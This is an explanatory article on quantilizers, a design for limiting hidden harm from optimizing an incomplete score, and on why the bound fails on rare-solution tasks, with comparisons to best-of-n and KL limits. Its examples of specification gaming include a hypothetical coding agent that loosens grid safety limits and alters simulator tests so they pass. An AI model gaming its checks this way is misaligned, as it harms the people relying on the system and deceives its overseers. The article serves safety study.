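# Why quantilizers lose their safety bound on tasks whose solutions are rare under human behavior

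## What is a quantilizer, and what does it guarantee?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that picks at random from the better actions in a trusted distribution. A conventional design would search for the single best action. The trusted distribution usually represents what people would do in the system's place. The system ranks those actions by a score its designers wrote, keeps only the top fraction, and draws one action from it. This design may give up the highest score, but it puts a mathematical limit on the average harm from anything the score leaves out.

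Jessica Taylor developed the idea in 2015 while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, and published it as a workshop paper in 2016. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a wiki entry last revised in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The theorems about quantilizers are short and exact, and they require only elementary probability.

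### Why an incomplete score is dangerous to maximize

AI researchers commonly model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer, which assigns a number, the utility, to each outcome and takes the action with the highest average utility. This causes problems when the utility function omits something the designers care about. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If the most profitable plan happens to involve a crash, the system will choose that plan without aiming for a crash, because its utility function doesn't penalize one.

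Hard optimization makes this kind of accident more likely. Taylor et al. (2016) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those others. Small versions of the problem already occur in experiments. A learning system that played the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximized its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never completed the race. Simulated creatures evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives both as cases of specification gaming, in which an agent scores highly on the explicit reward but does poorly by the designer's real wishes.

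Those failures were harmless, and researchers disagree about how bad the same failure would be in a very capable system. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that it tends towards catastrophe. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fully capable maximizer of a fixed score over outcomes stays above a safety threshold only if the score carries a prohibitively large amount of information about what the designers want. Under the same conditions, random behavior is safe, because great damage takes competence. They give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proof makes the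 strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that even this ever holds exactly. One of the mitigations they list is to keep the agent's behavior close to a base policy, and a quantilizer is an especially simple way to do that.

An older proposal was to build a satisficing agent, in the economist Herbert Simon's sense, which settles for a plan that is good enough. Taylor et al. describe a problem with this. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible, which meets the requirement. A score threshold sets a minimum for how good the plan must be but doesn't limit how strange it may be. In a quantilizer, that limit comes from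 the distribution it samples.

### How the choice works

The *base distribution*, written γ, is the trusted probability distribution over actions, typically what humans would do. An action can be as large as a whole plan. The *stated utility*, U, is the score the designers wrote down; if an action's results are uncertain, U(a) is its expected score. The system picks from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, ranked by U, where *q* is between 0 and 1.

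The *hidden cost*, c, is the harm that U does not measure. It is zero or positive for every action, and the system never observes it. One way to define it is to compare each action with doing nothing. If the designers' full preferences rank the action below doing nothing, c(a) is the shortfall; otherwise, c(a) is zero. The average hidden cost under the base distribution γ is k = Σ γ(a)·c(a), summed over all actions. When people call the base distribution safe, they mean that k is small.

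Given γ, U and q, the procedure is as follows.

1. Sort the actions that γ can produce from the highest stated utility to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, adding up the probabilities that γ gives to the actions, until the total reaches q.
3. Divide the probability of each action in this top portion by q, so that the probabilities again sum to 1. If the running total passes q partway through an action, that action receives only the probability still left over. Every action further down receives zero.
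4. Draw one action at random from the new distribution, Q.

Suppose that people would take four actions with base probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50, listed from highest to lowest stated utility, and that q is 0.1. The quantilizer takes the first action with probability 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Including all of the second would raise the total base probability from 0.05 to 0.20, which exceeds q, so the second action gets only the remaining 0.5. The other two get probability 0.

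At q = 1, the system keeps every action, so Q equals γ, which is pure imitation. As q approaches 0, the system maximizes stated utility over the actions that γ can produce. It never takes an action with zero probability under γ, whatever the value of q and however high the action's stated utility.

MIRI gives the example of an AI system with the goal of curing cancer, which might find that it can lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. An imperfect utility function could score that plan highly, but a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it if γ gives it a very low probability because hardly any human would do it. Similarly, building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice, since the maximizer will meet any threshold, but it is a poor way to quantilize if that action is very improbable under γ.

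### The bound on hidden cost

The guarantee rests on one fact about the procedure. Each action in the top portion has its probability divided by q, the action at the boundary gets no more than that, and the rest get nothing. So for every action a,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the base distribution. The largest factor by which a policy raises the probability of any action is its *probability ratio*, and for a quantilizer this is at most 1/q. Multiply both sides by c(a), which is never negative, and add up over all actions:

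Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a) = k/q.

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost. It is at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of sampling from the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01, so the bound loosens as q shrinks.

The proof doesn't use the stated utility U, so the bound holds even if the designer chose U badly or someone tampered with it. The bound depends only on how much the procedure can raise an action's probability. The proof also uses no knowledge of c beyond its average. To bound the chance of one kind of disaster, let c be 1 for actions that cause it and 0 for all others. The expected value of c is then the probability of the disaster, which a quantilizer can raise by at most a factor of 1/q.

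A small example shows that the bound is tight. Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions, one with a hidden cost of 100 and the rest with none, so the mean cost k is 1. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks uniformly among the ten actions with the highest stated utility. If the harmful action is among those ten, the expected hidden cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is exactly k/q. Otherwise, it is zero. If all 100 actions instead had a hidden cost of 1, k would still be 1, but the quantilizer's expected cost would be 1 whatever the ranking. The expected cost reaches the bound only when all of the hidden cost lies in the top q fraction of actions, so the bound describes the worst case consistent with the average.

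The bound also limits only the average cost, so in the bad arrangement the system still has a one in ten chance of taking the action with a cost of 100.

### Why a quantilizer is the best rule of its kind

Taylor also proved a converse, that no other rule gets more stated utility under the same guarantee. Suppose a policy P guarantees, for every possible cost function, that expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base average. If all the hidden cost falls on a single action a, the expected cost is γ(a)·c(a) under the base distribution and P(a)·c(a) under the policy, so the guarantee requires P(a) to be at most γ(a)/q. The same argument applies to every action, so the guarantee amounts to a cap on the probability of each one.

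When each action's probability is capped at γ(a)/q, the policy that maximizes expected stated utility gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This policy is the q-quantilizer.

Carey restates the theorem for an arbitrary policy and adds the case of actions that γ never produces. If a policy gives any probability to such an action, its expected loss has no upper bound, because the action's cost can be arbitrarily large without changing the average cost under γ. The theorem compares guarantees that hold for all cost functions, so designers who know something about which actions are harmful could use that knowledge to do better.

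Taylor also reads the result as a contest. The designers choose a policy, and an adversary who knows the policy then distributes the hidden cost to do the most harm, keeping the average cost under γ at or below k. The adversary does best by putting all the cost on the action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is 1/q, the policy's expected cost is k/q. For any given factor, no policy does better than quantilizing, so the designers only have to choose the q that maximizes average stated utility minus k/q.

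Suppose the 100 equally likely actions have stated utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, utility and cost are measured in the same units, and k is 1.

| q | Actions kept | Average stated utility | Worst expected hidden cost (k/q) | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50.5 | 1 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75.5 | 2 | 73.5 |
| 0.14 | 14 | 93.5 | 7.1 | 86.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 95.5 | 10 | 85.5 |
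| 0.02 | 2 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The guaranteed total is highest at q = 0.14. Adding one more action to the pool raises it as long as that action's stated utility exceeds the total guaranteed so far, because a wider pool dilutes any harm the adversary has planted. Choosing between the top two actions guarantees no more than imitating people. If U hardly distinguished between the actions, the best q would be 1, since departing from γ would add risk for almost no gain. If k were exactly zero, the designers could safely take the top action within the fence. If the guaranteed total were below the value of doing nothing at every q, they should have the system do nothing.

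The contest gives a precise form to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Here U is an estimate of true value that is too high by at most k on average over ordinary actions, but it may be badly wrong about any particular one. A maximizer picks the action with the highest estimate, which may have a large error. The exercise is useful even if there is no real adversary, because designers who cannot tell where their score fails may reasonably plan for the worst case, though the resulting guarantee will often be more pessimistic than the facts warrant.

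### Which hidden effects the guarantee covers

The proof of the bound relies on c never being negative, which means that whatever the score leaves out can do harm but never good. Carey drops this assumption. He splits true performance into the stated utility and a hidden effect, which may be positive or negative, and assumes only that the hidden effect averages no worse than −k under human demonstrations. He reasons that teachers who forget to put something into the score should still show it in their behavior. The best policy then depends on how large the hidden effects can get, and in which direction.

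Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden effects may be terrible but no action's hidden benefit exceeds some amount B. Taylor's original setting is the case B = 0. For a positive B, the guarantee becomes the average stated utility, minus k/q, minus B(1 − q)/q, where the last term covers the loss of hidden benefits. Suppose the ten best-scoring of the 100 actions each have a hidden effect of −100 and the other ninety each have an effect of +10. The average is −1, so k is 1 and the demonstrations look nearly harmless. A 0.1-quantilizer discards the ninety good actions and has an expected hidden effect of −100, of which k/q accounts for only 10.

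If hidden effects instead can be no worse than −B but can be arbitrarily good, either plain maximization or plain imitation offers the best guarantee. A maximizer is guaranteed at least the top stated utility minus B, and an imitator at least the average stated utility minus k. A quantilizer with q below 1 has a lower guarantee than the better of the two, because the adversary can put the full loss of B on every action the quantilizer keeps and balance the average with a large benefit on an action it discards. With the utilities in the table and a floor of −30, a 0.1-quantilizer is guaranteed 95.5 − 30 = 65.5, while a maximizer is guaranteed 70. With a floor of −80, the guarantees are 20 for the maximizer, 15.5 for the quantilizer and 49.5 for the imitator.

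If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the base distribution γ exactly keeps any guarantee. Every other policy makes at least one action more likely and at least one less likely. The adversary can assign an enormous harm to an action that has become more likely and offset it with an enormous benefit on one that has become less likely. Suppose one of the quantilizer's ten remaining actions has a hidden effect of −100,000 and a discarded one has +100,000. The base distribution averages zero, while the quantilizer averages −10,000. Larger hidden effects can make the loss arbitrarily large. Even a mild departure from human behavior, such as q = 0.9, fails in the same way. Carey concludes that, in theory, quantilizers give useful guarantees only when hidden effects have an upper limit.

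This matters because ordinary human actions may have large effects in both directions. Small choices can have large consequences much later (butterfly effects), and a sufficiently capable system might foresee which choices turn out well and which badly. The average effect of human behavior could then look mild only because enormous harms and benefits cancel out. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 units of good and half do 1,000 units of harm. The net effect is zero, but the hidden cost counts only the harm, so k is 500. At q = 0.1 the bound is 5,000, which exceeds the cost of the worst single action and so rules nothing out. MIRI reports this as one of the weaknesses that Taylor identified. Ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when the actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also when the system faces the same kind of decision many times.

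The worry is strongest for an open-ended autonomous system whose actions have consequences far into the future. It is weaker for a contained task, where designers can plausibly say that the score and the behavior people demonstrate together capture everything important, and that ignoring most human actions gives up no rare and enormous benefit. Even then, the loss would occur only if actions with high stated utility tended to fall in the harmful half of the distribution. The theorem can't show whether they do, because it assumes nothing about how U relates to the harm.

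All of the guarantees also take γ as given. Taylor et al. regard choosing γ as the main problem with quantilizers, because it is hard to define a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1%, say, will probably solve the task.

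## What happens to the guarantee when few human attempts would succeed?

For some of the tasks people would most like to hand to an AI system, even the top 1% of ordinary human behavior contains almost no solutions. If one human attempt in a million would work, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will almost always pick a failure. The designers can shrink q until only solutions remain, but this raises the cost bound k/q.

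### How success and the cost bound change with q

The *solution rate*, p, is the probability that one action drawn from the base distribution solves the task. We assume for now that the stated utility ranks every solution above every failure, which is the best case for the system.

If q is at most p, every action that the quantilizer keeps is a solution, so it always succeeds. If q is larger than p, it keeps all the solutions and some failures as well. Dividing by q raises the total probability of the solutions from p to p/q. One formula covers both cases:

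probability of success = min(1, p/q).

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most k/q, where k is the expected hidden cost of an ordinary human attempt. To succeed reliably, it needs q to be no larger than p, the fraction of human attempts that would succeed, so the lowest bound available is k/p, at q = p. That bound is five times the expected hidden cost of a human attempt if one attempt in five would succeed, and a million times if one in a million would. Lowering q below p loosens the bound further, and it improves the result only if some solutions are better than others.

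A less accurate score lowers the chance of success but doesn't change the safety bound. Suppose one action in a million is a solution, and ten in a million are failures that score just as highly and are evenly mixed with the solutions in the ranking. Even with a very small q, the quantilizer succeeds only about one time in eleven. For it to succeed reliably, high-scoring failures must be much rarer than solutions, which gets harder to achieve as solutions get rarer. No score can raise the chance of success above min(1, p/q), where p is the chance that a human attempt succeeds, because a quantilizer never multiplies the probability of any action by more than 1/q.

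### The cost of one solution

Designers might hope to settle for a modest chance of success in exchange for a much better bound. Take p = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and measure hidden cost in units that make k equal to 1. At q = 0.01, the system succeeds once in 10,000 runs and the bound is 100. At q = 10⁻⁴, it succeeds once in 100 runs and the bound is 10,000. Dividing the bound by the chance of success gives a million both times. For any q from p up to 1, the q cancels:

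(k/q) ÷ (p/q) = k/p.

The safety bound divided by the probability of success is therefore the same whether the system imitates people or quantilizes at q = p, the largest q at which it always succeeds. Lowering q further raises the bound without making success more likely, so the ratio gets worse.

k/p is also the expected total harm if people keep trying, and each attempt is acted on, until one succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, success takes 1/p attempts on average. Each attempt does an average of k in hidden harm, so the expected total is k/p, provided that the harms add up. Running a quantilizer with a larger q until it succeeds gives the same bound, since it takes q/p runs on average and the expected harm of each is at most k/q.

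The total has two parts:

k/p = (average hidden cost of a solution) + (1/p − 1) × (average hidden cost of a failure).

A quantilizer with q = p never carries out a failure, so its expected cost is only the first part of the sum. Its bound is still the whole sum, because designers who know only the average cost k cannot tell how much of the harm comes from solutions and how much from failures. If every failure is harmless, the solutions must have an average cost of k/p.

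How reassuring this is depends on whether people have already accepted that much harm. If a field reached its first success after 10,000 attempts and nobody regrets the side effects of those attempts, a guarantee that one run of the system will do no more expected harm than all of them together is useful. The comparison loses its meaning when solutions are so rare that humanity could never have found one by trial. At p = 10⁻¹⁵, eight billion people each making one attempt a day would need about 340 years on average to succeed once.

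### When the bound on catastrophe becomes vacuous

The same tradeoff applies to the chance of a single catastrophe. The *catastrophe rate*, ε, is the probability that one action drawn from the base distribution causes a catastrophe. A quantilizer causes one with probability at most ε/q. Once q is as small as ε, this limit reaches 1 and is a *vacuous bound*, meaning it rules nothing out.

The table shows the chance of success on a task with p = 10⁻⁶ when ε = 10⁻⁹, or one catastrophe in a billion ordinary actions.

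| q | Bound on the probability of catastrophe (ε/q) | Probability of success if p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 (vacuous) | 1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000 (vacuous) | 1 |

If the designers tolerate a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, they can set q no lower than 10⁻⁶, which is just low enough for the task in the table. For a task with p = 10⁻⁸, the same limit on q leaves a 1% chance of success. In general, a tolerated risk r requires q to be at least ε/r, while reliable success requires q to be at most p, so p must be at least ε/r. For a reliable solver, the bound is therefore non-vacuous only if p is greater than ε, meaning that solutions are more common than catastrophes in ordinary human behavior.

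It is hard to establish that catastrophes are rarer than successes when both are rare. If people have made n independent attempts without a catastrophe, a standard statistical rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on ε, the chance of catastrophe per attempt, at about 3/n. Supporting ε = 10⁻⁹ by counting alone would therefore take about three billion attempts without a catastrophe. If people have made a million attempts at a task with no success and no catastrophe, either rate could be as high as three in a million, and nobody can tell from that record which is larger. Designers would need some other argument, such as a physical limit on how much damage one attempt could do.

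### When quantilizing is worth the risk

The calculation so far leaves out the value of a solution, and a designer might accept a very weak bound for a cure for cancer. Whether the benefit outweighs the worst expected harm depends on the quantilizer's guaranteed value, E[U] − k/q, which is its average stated utility minus the cost bound. Here we assume that doing nothing has a stated utility of zero and that U is never negative, so that a failed attempt counts as zero.

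Because of the cap on each action's probability, the quantilizer's average stated utility is at most 1/q times the average under the base distribution. Writing Q for the quantilizer and γ for the base distribution, and subtracting k/q from both sides, gives

E_Q[U] − k/q ≤ (E_γ[U] − k)/q.

The expression in brackets on the right is the guaranteed value of plain imitation. If it is zero or negative, so is the left side for any q. Quantilizing can make a positive guarantee up to 1/q times larger, but it can't create a positive guarantee if imitation doesn't already have one.

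For an all-or-nothing task whose solution is worth V, imitation's guaranteed value is pV − k, which is positive only if V exceeds k/p. With p = 10⁻⁶ and k = 1, the solution must be worth more than a million. If it is worth three million, the guaranteed value is 2 for imitation, 200 for a quantilizer at q = 0.01, and two million at q = 10⁻⁶. If it is worth half a million, those figures become −0.5, −50 and −500,000, and the designers get the best guarantee by doing nothing.

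To meet this condition, the designers must already think it worthwhile, under worst-case assumptions, to let one randomly chosen person make one attempt and act on it. Almost every attempt at a very hard task fails, so the condition holds only if the average hidden harm from an attempt is tiny compared with the value of a solution.

The result has an exception when U counts the known losses from failure. For example, one proposal in 100 might solve a research problem, for a gain of 1,000, while each of the others wastes 20 units of money and staff time. The designers know about the waste, so they include it in U. With k = 1, imitation has a guaranteed value of 10 − 19.8 − 1 = −10.8. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 ranks the wasteful proposals low and carries out only solutions, so its guaranteed value is 1,000 − 100 = 900.

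Even here, the average benefit of a human attempt, before subtracting the known costs of failure, must exceed the hidden cost k. This is because replacing every negative value of U with zero cannot lower the quantilizer's average, and the inequality above then applies to the new scores. In the example, the average benefit is 10 and the hidden cost is 1. A quantilizer can help designers avoid the known costs of failure, but the same condition still applies to harms that the score leaves out.

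### Tasks outside ordinary human behavior

The arithmetic underlies a common objection to using a quantilizer for a single hard decision. The method suits tasks such as stacking one block on another, where an action at the 99th percentile of the score is good enough and most of the danger lies in strange actions further up, say beyond the 99.99th percentile. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks an action from that dangerous region only 1% of the time. But an action at the 99th percentile wouldn't be enough to cure cancer or to supervise the training of an AI system more capable than people. A quantilizer built for those tasks would have to do something unlikely under human behavior, so its designers couldn't also limit it to likely actions.

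The objection applies to MIRI's cancer example. Hardly any human would try to lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease, but hardly any would find a real cure either, so the base distribution gives both plans a low probability. Shrinking q enough to make the cure likely also raises the limit on the harmful plan's probability. If the score ranks the harmful plan above the cure, the system also becomes more likely to choose the harmful plan.

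The online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches the same conclusion by considering how someone might build a quantilizer. A generative model is a system that produces new samples resembling its training data, such as a language model trained on human writing. The post proposes using one as the base distribution and asking it how a good person would accomplish a task. One sample is very unlikely to describe a plan for taking over the world and, for the same reason, very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes the output more powerful, but also less typical of the people whose behavior the designers trusted.

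The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. The formulas support this for the guaranteed bound, though the actual danger could grow much more slowly than the bound. The post also objects that quantilizing takes a lot of compute. A system must draw about a million samples to find one action in the top millionth, which is equivalent to halving the range of possibilities only 20 times. The post suggests that developers would probably gain more capability by training a larger model for longer.

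A commenter on the post replied that quantilizers are meant as an alternative to systems that optimize directly, not as a way to make generative models safer. The commenter considered them the safer option when the base distribution is in fact safe and the task needs little filtering. That is a fair defense for easy tasks, but it doesn't cover hard ones. The commenter also expected the statistical tradeoff to matter less than flaws in the base distribution. The two problems are hard to separate, because the factor 1/q multiplies any flaw. If the true catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁷ and the designers believe it is 10⁻⁹, the real bound at q = 0.01 is one in 100,000. At q = 10⁻⁶ it is one in ten, while the designers expected one in a thousand.

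MIRI mentions a variant, "targeted-impact" quantilization, that might bring many of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in harm. The designers would name a restricted domain in which the system must have a low impact and leave it free to have a large impact elsewhere. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that it is unclear how this would avoid the tradeoff, since the procedure appears to be the same. It could help by shrinking k, since harm inside a small domain should be less than harm of every kind. The factor 1/q would remain, so harm in that domain would still have to be rare in proportion to the rarity of solutions.

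### AlphaGo's move 37

Move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol is a famous example of an action that people would rarely take. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee, the winner of 18 world titles, in March 2016. After the match, DeepMind's owner, Google, reported that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. Google DeepMind gives the same figure on its page about AlphaGo and calls the move pivotal.

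If the base distribution is human play and the task is to find exactly this move, which the score ranks first, then p = 10⁻⁴. A quantilizer plays the move one time in 1,000 at q = 0.1 and one time in 100 at q = 0.01. It plays the move reliably only if q is 10⁻⁴ or less, where the hidden cost could be 10,000 times that of human play. This is harmless in Go, because winning is all that matters and the score can capture it completely, so k = 0 and there is no reason to quantilize.

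The same rarity in a laboratory or a power station would weaken the guarantee but not necessarily void it. If one ordinary action in a billion caused a catastrophe, a reliable quantilizer's chance of causing one would be at most 10⁻⁹/10⁻⁴, or one in 100,000. The guarantee can fail when a plan needs several such choices. Three independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, have a joint probability of 10⁻¹². If the catastrophe rate for whole plans is still one in a billion, the bound for a system that reliably finds all three is 10⁻⁹/10⁻¹², or 1,000, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

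The one-in-10,000 estimate is for one particular move, while p is the total probability of all actions that would succeed. If other moves in that position would also have led to a win, then p for the task of winning was higher than one in 10,000. The same applies to any long piece of work, such as a research plan. The exact wording of a successful plan is extremely unlikely under human behavior, but the probability that someone writes some successful plan may be reasonably high.

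The 1 in 10,000 estimate doesn't mean that people never play such moves. Google gave the same estimate for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. An estimate for human play in general may be far too low for an exceptional player on a good day, so p depends on whose behavior the designers choose as the base distribution.

### What counts as one action

The solution rate depends just as much on what counts as one action. Designers can define an action as a single move, a complete plan or a policy, which is a rule for what the system does in every situation it might meet. The theorem holds for each definition, but p, k and q mean different things in each case.

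To apply the theory to tasks with many steps, Carey treats each whole policy as one action and adds up the stated reward and the hidden effect over a complete run. He tested this on Hopper, a simulated robot that moves by hopping. The stated reward was for leaning forward, while the real aim was to travel forward and stay upright. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while those with larger values of q did only slightly better. No guarantee covers this task, because its hidden effects have no upper limit, but the result shows that a useful gain can require a small q even on a simple problem.

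His data also show how quickly whole runs become scarce. He had 3,835 human runs of Hopper, so the top 1% contains about 38. If a kind of success occurs less than once in 3,835 runs, a collection of that size may contain no example of it. A system that learns only from recorded runs would then have no solution to select, however small the designers make q.

Work looks much easier when it is quantilized in smaller units. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and one person in ten would get each step right, independently of the others. Then p is 0.1 for each step but 10⁻¹⁰ for the whole plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chose each step separately would get every step right. But its guarantee would be narrower, because it would limit the harm of each step on its own and may not cover harm that comes from the combination of steps.

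Designers could also enlarge the unit to cover many attempts at once. They could ask what 1,000 researchers working separately would do and count the group as successful if anyone succeeds. If p is one in a million for one person, it is about one in a thousand for the group, so the system needs only q = 0.001. But the group also does 1,000 times as much hidden harm on average, which cancels the reduction in 1/q and leaves k/p at about a million times the harm of one attempt. A larger unit improves k/p only if the group does better than separate attempts would, for instance because its members learn from one another's failures.

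## Can a different way of choosing actions keep the guarantee?

Taylor proved that a quantilizer gets the most stated utility for a given probability ratio. This leaves open whether a rule built on a different principle could solve a hard task and still limit the harm. A short argument shows that none can if the designers know only the average hidden cost under the base distribution. A rule that does better must use some further fact about where the harm lies.

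### The limit on every policy

Take any policy P, however it picks its actions, and let s be the probability that it solves the task. Under the base distribution, the solutions have a total probability of p. If R is the policy's probability ratio, P gives each solution at most R times its base probability, so all the solutions together get at most R·p. That total is s, so

R ≥ s/p.

If people solve a task one time in a million, a policy that always solves it must make some action at least a million times as likely as it is under human behavior. A policy that solves it half the time must make some action at least 500,000 times as likely. If people would never produce a solution, the factor is infinite for any policy that sometimes does.

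As far as the designers know, all the hidden cost could lie in the solutions, at k/p each, and the policy's expected hidden cost would then be s·k/p. This holds whether the policy samples, searches or asks a committee. A quantilizer with q = p reaches this limit, so other rules can at best match it.

Designers might ask for a weaker guarantee that covers only the kinds of harm a machine-learning system could learn to recognize, so that the imaginary adversary can no longer hide harm in an arbitrary set of actions. This guarantee can have a factor smaller than s/p only on tasks where success is hard to recognize. If a learning system can recognize solutions, then "being a solution" is a learnable property, and the policy makes it s/p times more common than it is among human attempts. A guarantee that covers every learnable property therefore needs a factor of at least s/p. On tasks where success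 is hard to recognize, the designers would also struggle to write a useful score.

### Best-of-n sampling

The most common practical substitute for a quantilizer is *best-of-n*, which draws n samples from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. It is easier to build because it doesn't require finding the score that marks the top fraction q.

The system can choose an action only if that action appears among the n samples, which happens with probability at most n·γ(a). The probability ratio is therefore at most n, and the cost bound is nk. Assuming again that the score ranks solutions first, the system succeeds if at least one sample is a solution, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁶ and k = 1, the cost bound and success probability are as follows.

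| Samples (n) | Cost bound (nk) | Success of best-of-n | Success of a quantilizer with the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 million | 63% | 100% |
| 3 million | 3 million | 95% | 100% |
| 4.6 million | 4.6 million | 99% | 100% |

The two methods are nearly the same while success is unlikely. At n = 1/p, best-of-n has the bound k/p but succeeds only 63% of the time, because a million draws have a 37% chance of containing no solution. Raising the success rate to 99% makes the bound 4.6 times as large.

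A small change closes most of the gap. The system can draw n samples, keep the m with the highest scores, and pick one of those at random. The probability ratio is then at most n/m. Drawing 100 million samples and choosing among the best 100 keeps the bound at a million and succeeds about 96% of the time, because so large a sample is unlikely to contain far fewer than 100 solutions. The improvement comes entirely from extra computation, which brings the system closer to the quantilizer's result but never past it.

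### Limits on KL divergence

Developers who train language models usually limit an average where a quantilizer limits a maximum. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) of a policy P from the base distribution γ is

KL = Σ P(a)·ln(P(a)/γ(a)).

A policy's KL divergence from human behavior is the average logarithm of the factor by which the policy changes each action's probability, where the average is over the policy's own choices. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by 1/q, so its KL divergence is ln(1/q), which is 13.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at q = 10⁻⁶. Any policy that is certain to solve a task with p = 10⁻⁶ must have a KL divergence at least this large.

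Suppose, then, that designers allow any policy within 13.8 nats of human behavior, and that the catastrophe rate ε is 10⁻⁹. Let x be the policy's probability of causing a catastrophe. Grouping the actions into catastrophes and everything else, and spending as little divergence as possible within each group, gives

KL ≥ x·ln(x/ε) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − ε)).

The right side is at least x·ln(1/ε) − ln 2, because the terms that don't involve ε add up to no less than −ln 2. With ln(1/ε) = 20.7 and ln 2 = 0.69, the budget therefore requires

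x ≤ (13.8 + 0.69)/20.7 ≈ 0.70.

Solving the first inequality exactly gives a bound of 0.696. A policy can reach this bound by raising the total probability of the catastrophic actions from one in a billion to 0.696 and scaling down the probabilities of all other actions to fit. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence causes a catastrophe with probability at most 10⁻⁹/10⁻⁶, or one in a thousand.

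The difference comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. Raising an action's probability by a factor of a billion uses only one and a half times as much of the budget as raising it by a factor of a million. For a KL limit alone to give the quantilizer's one-in-a-thousand guarantee, the designers would have to cut the budget to about 0.013 nats, and no policy within that budget solves the task more than about 0.2% of the time.

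A KL limit does not bound expected hidden cost in general. Suppose an action has a base probability of 10⁻¹² and a hidden cost of 10¹², which adds 1 to the average cost k. A policy that takes this action once in a thousand runs and otherwise imitates people has a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats and an expected hidden cost of a billion. Making the action rarer and its cost higher raises the expected cost without limit while k stays the same.

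*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, proves a result of this kind. That method trains a model to maximize a score learned from people's judgments, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The outcome depends on the errors in the learned score. If they are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high score with no more true utility than the original model.

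The calculations above show what a KL limit permits, but a particular trained policy may be much safer. The policy that maximizes average score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each base probability by e^(U(a)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If U is 1 for solutions and 0 for failures, and β is about 0.054, so that e^(1/β) is 10⁸, this policy solves the one-in-a-million task 99% of the time. It makes each solution about 990,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This ratio equals s/p, so no policy with the same chance of success can have a smaller maximum ratio.

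A single scoring error can undo this. If a harmful action with a base probability of 10⁻¹² is mistakenly scored 2, its multiplier is 10¹⁶, and the policy takes it 99% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ takes it one time in a million, however high its score, because it uses scores only to rank actions. With a KL penalty, designers could get some of this protection by capping the score so that no action scores above an ordinary solution.

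### Adding log-probability to the score

Another idea is to penalize each action for being unusual, so that the system chooses the action with the highest value of U(a) + β·ln γ(a). This looks almost the same as the KL-penalized objective, which is the policy's average of U(a) + β·ln γ(a) plus β times the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices.

The entropy term keeps the policy random. Without it, the objective is an average of one fixed total per action, so the best policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest total. If that action has base probability γ(a), the probability ratio is 1/γ(a) and the only remaining cost bound is k/γ(a).

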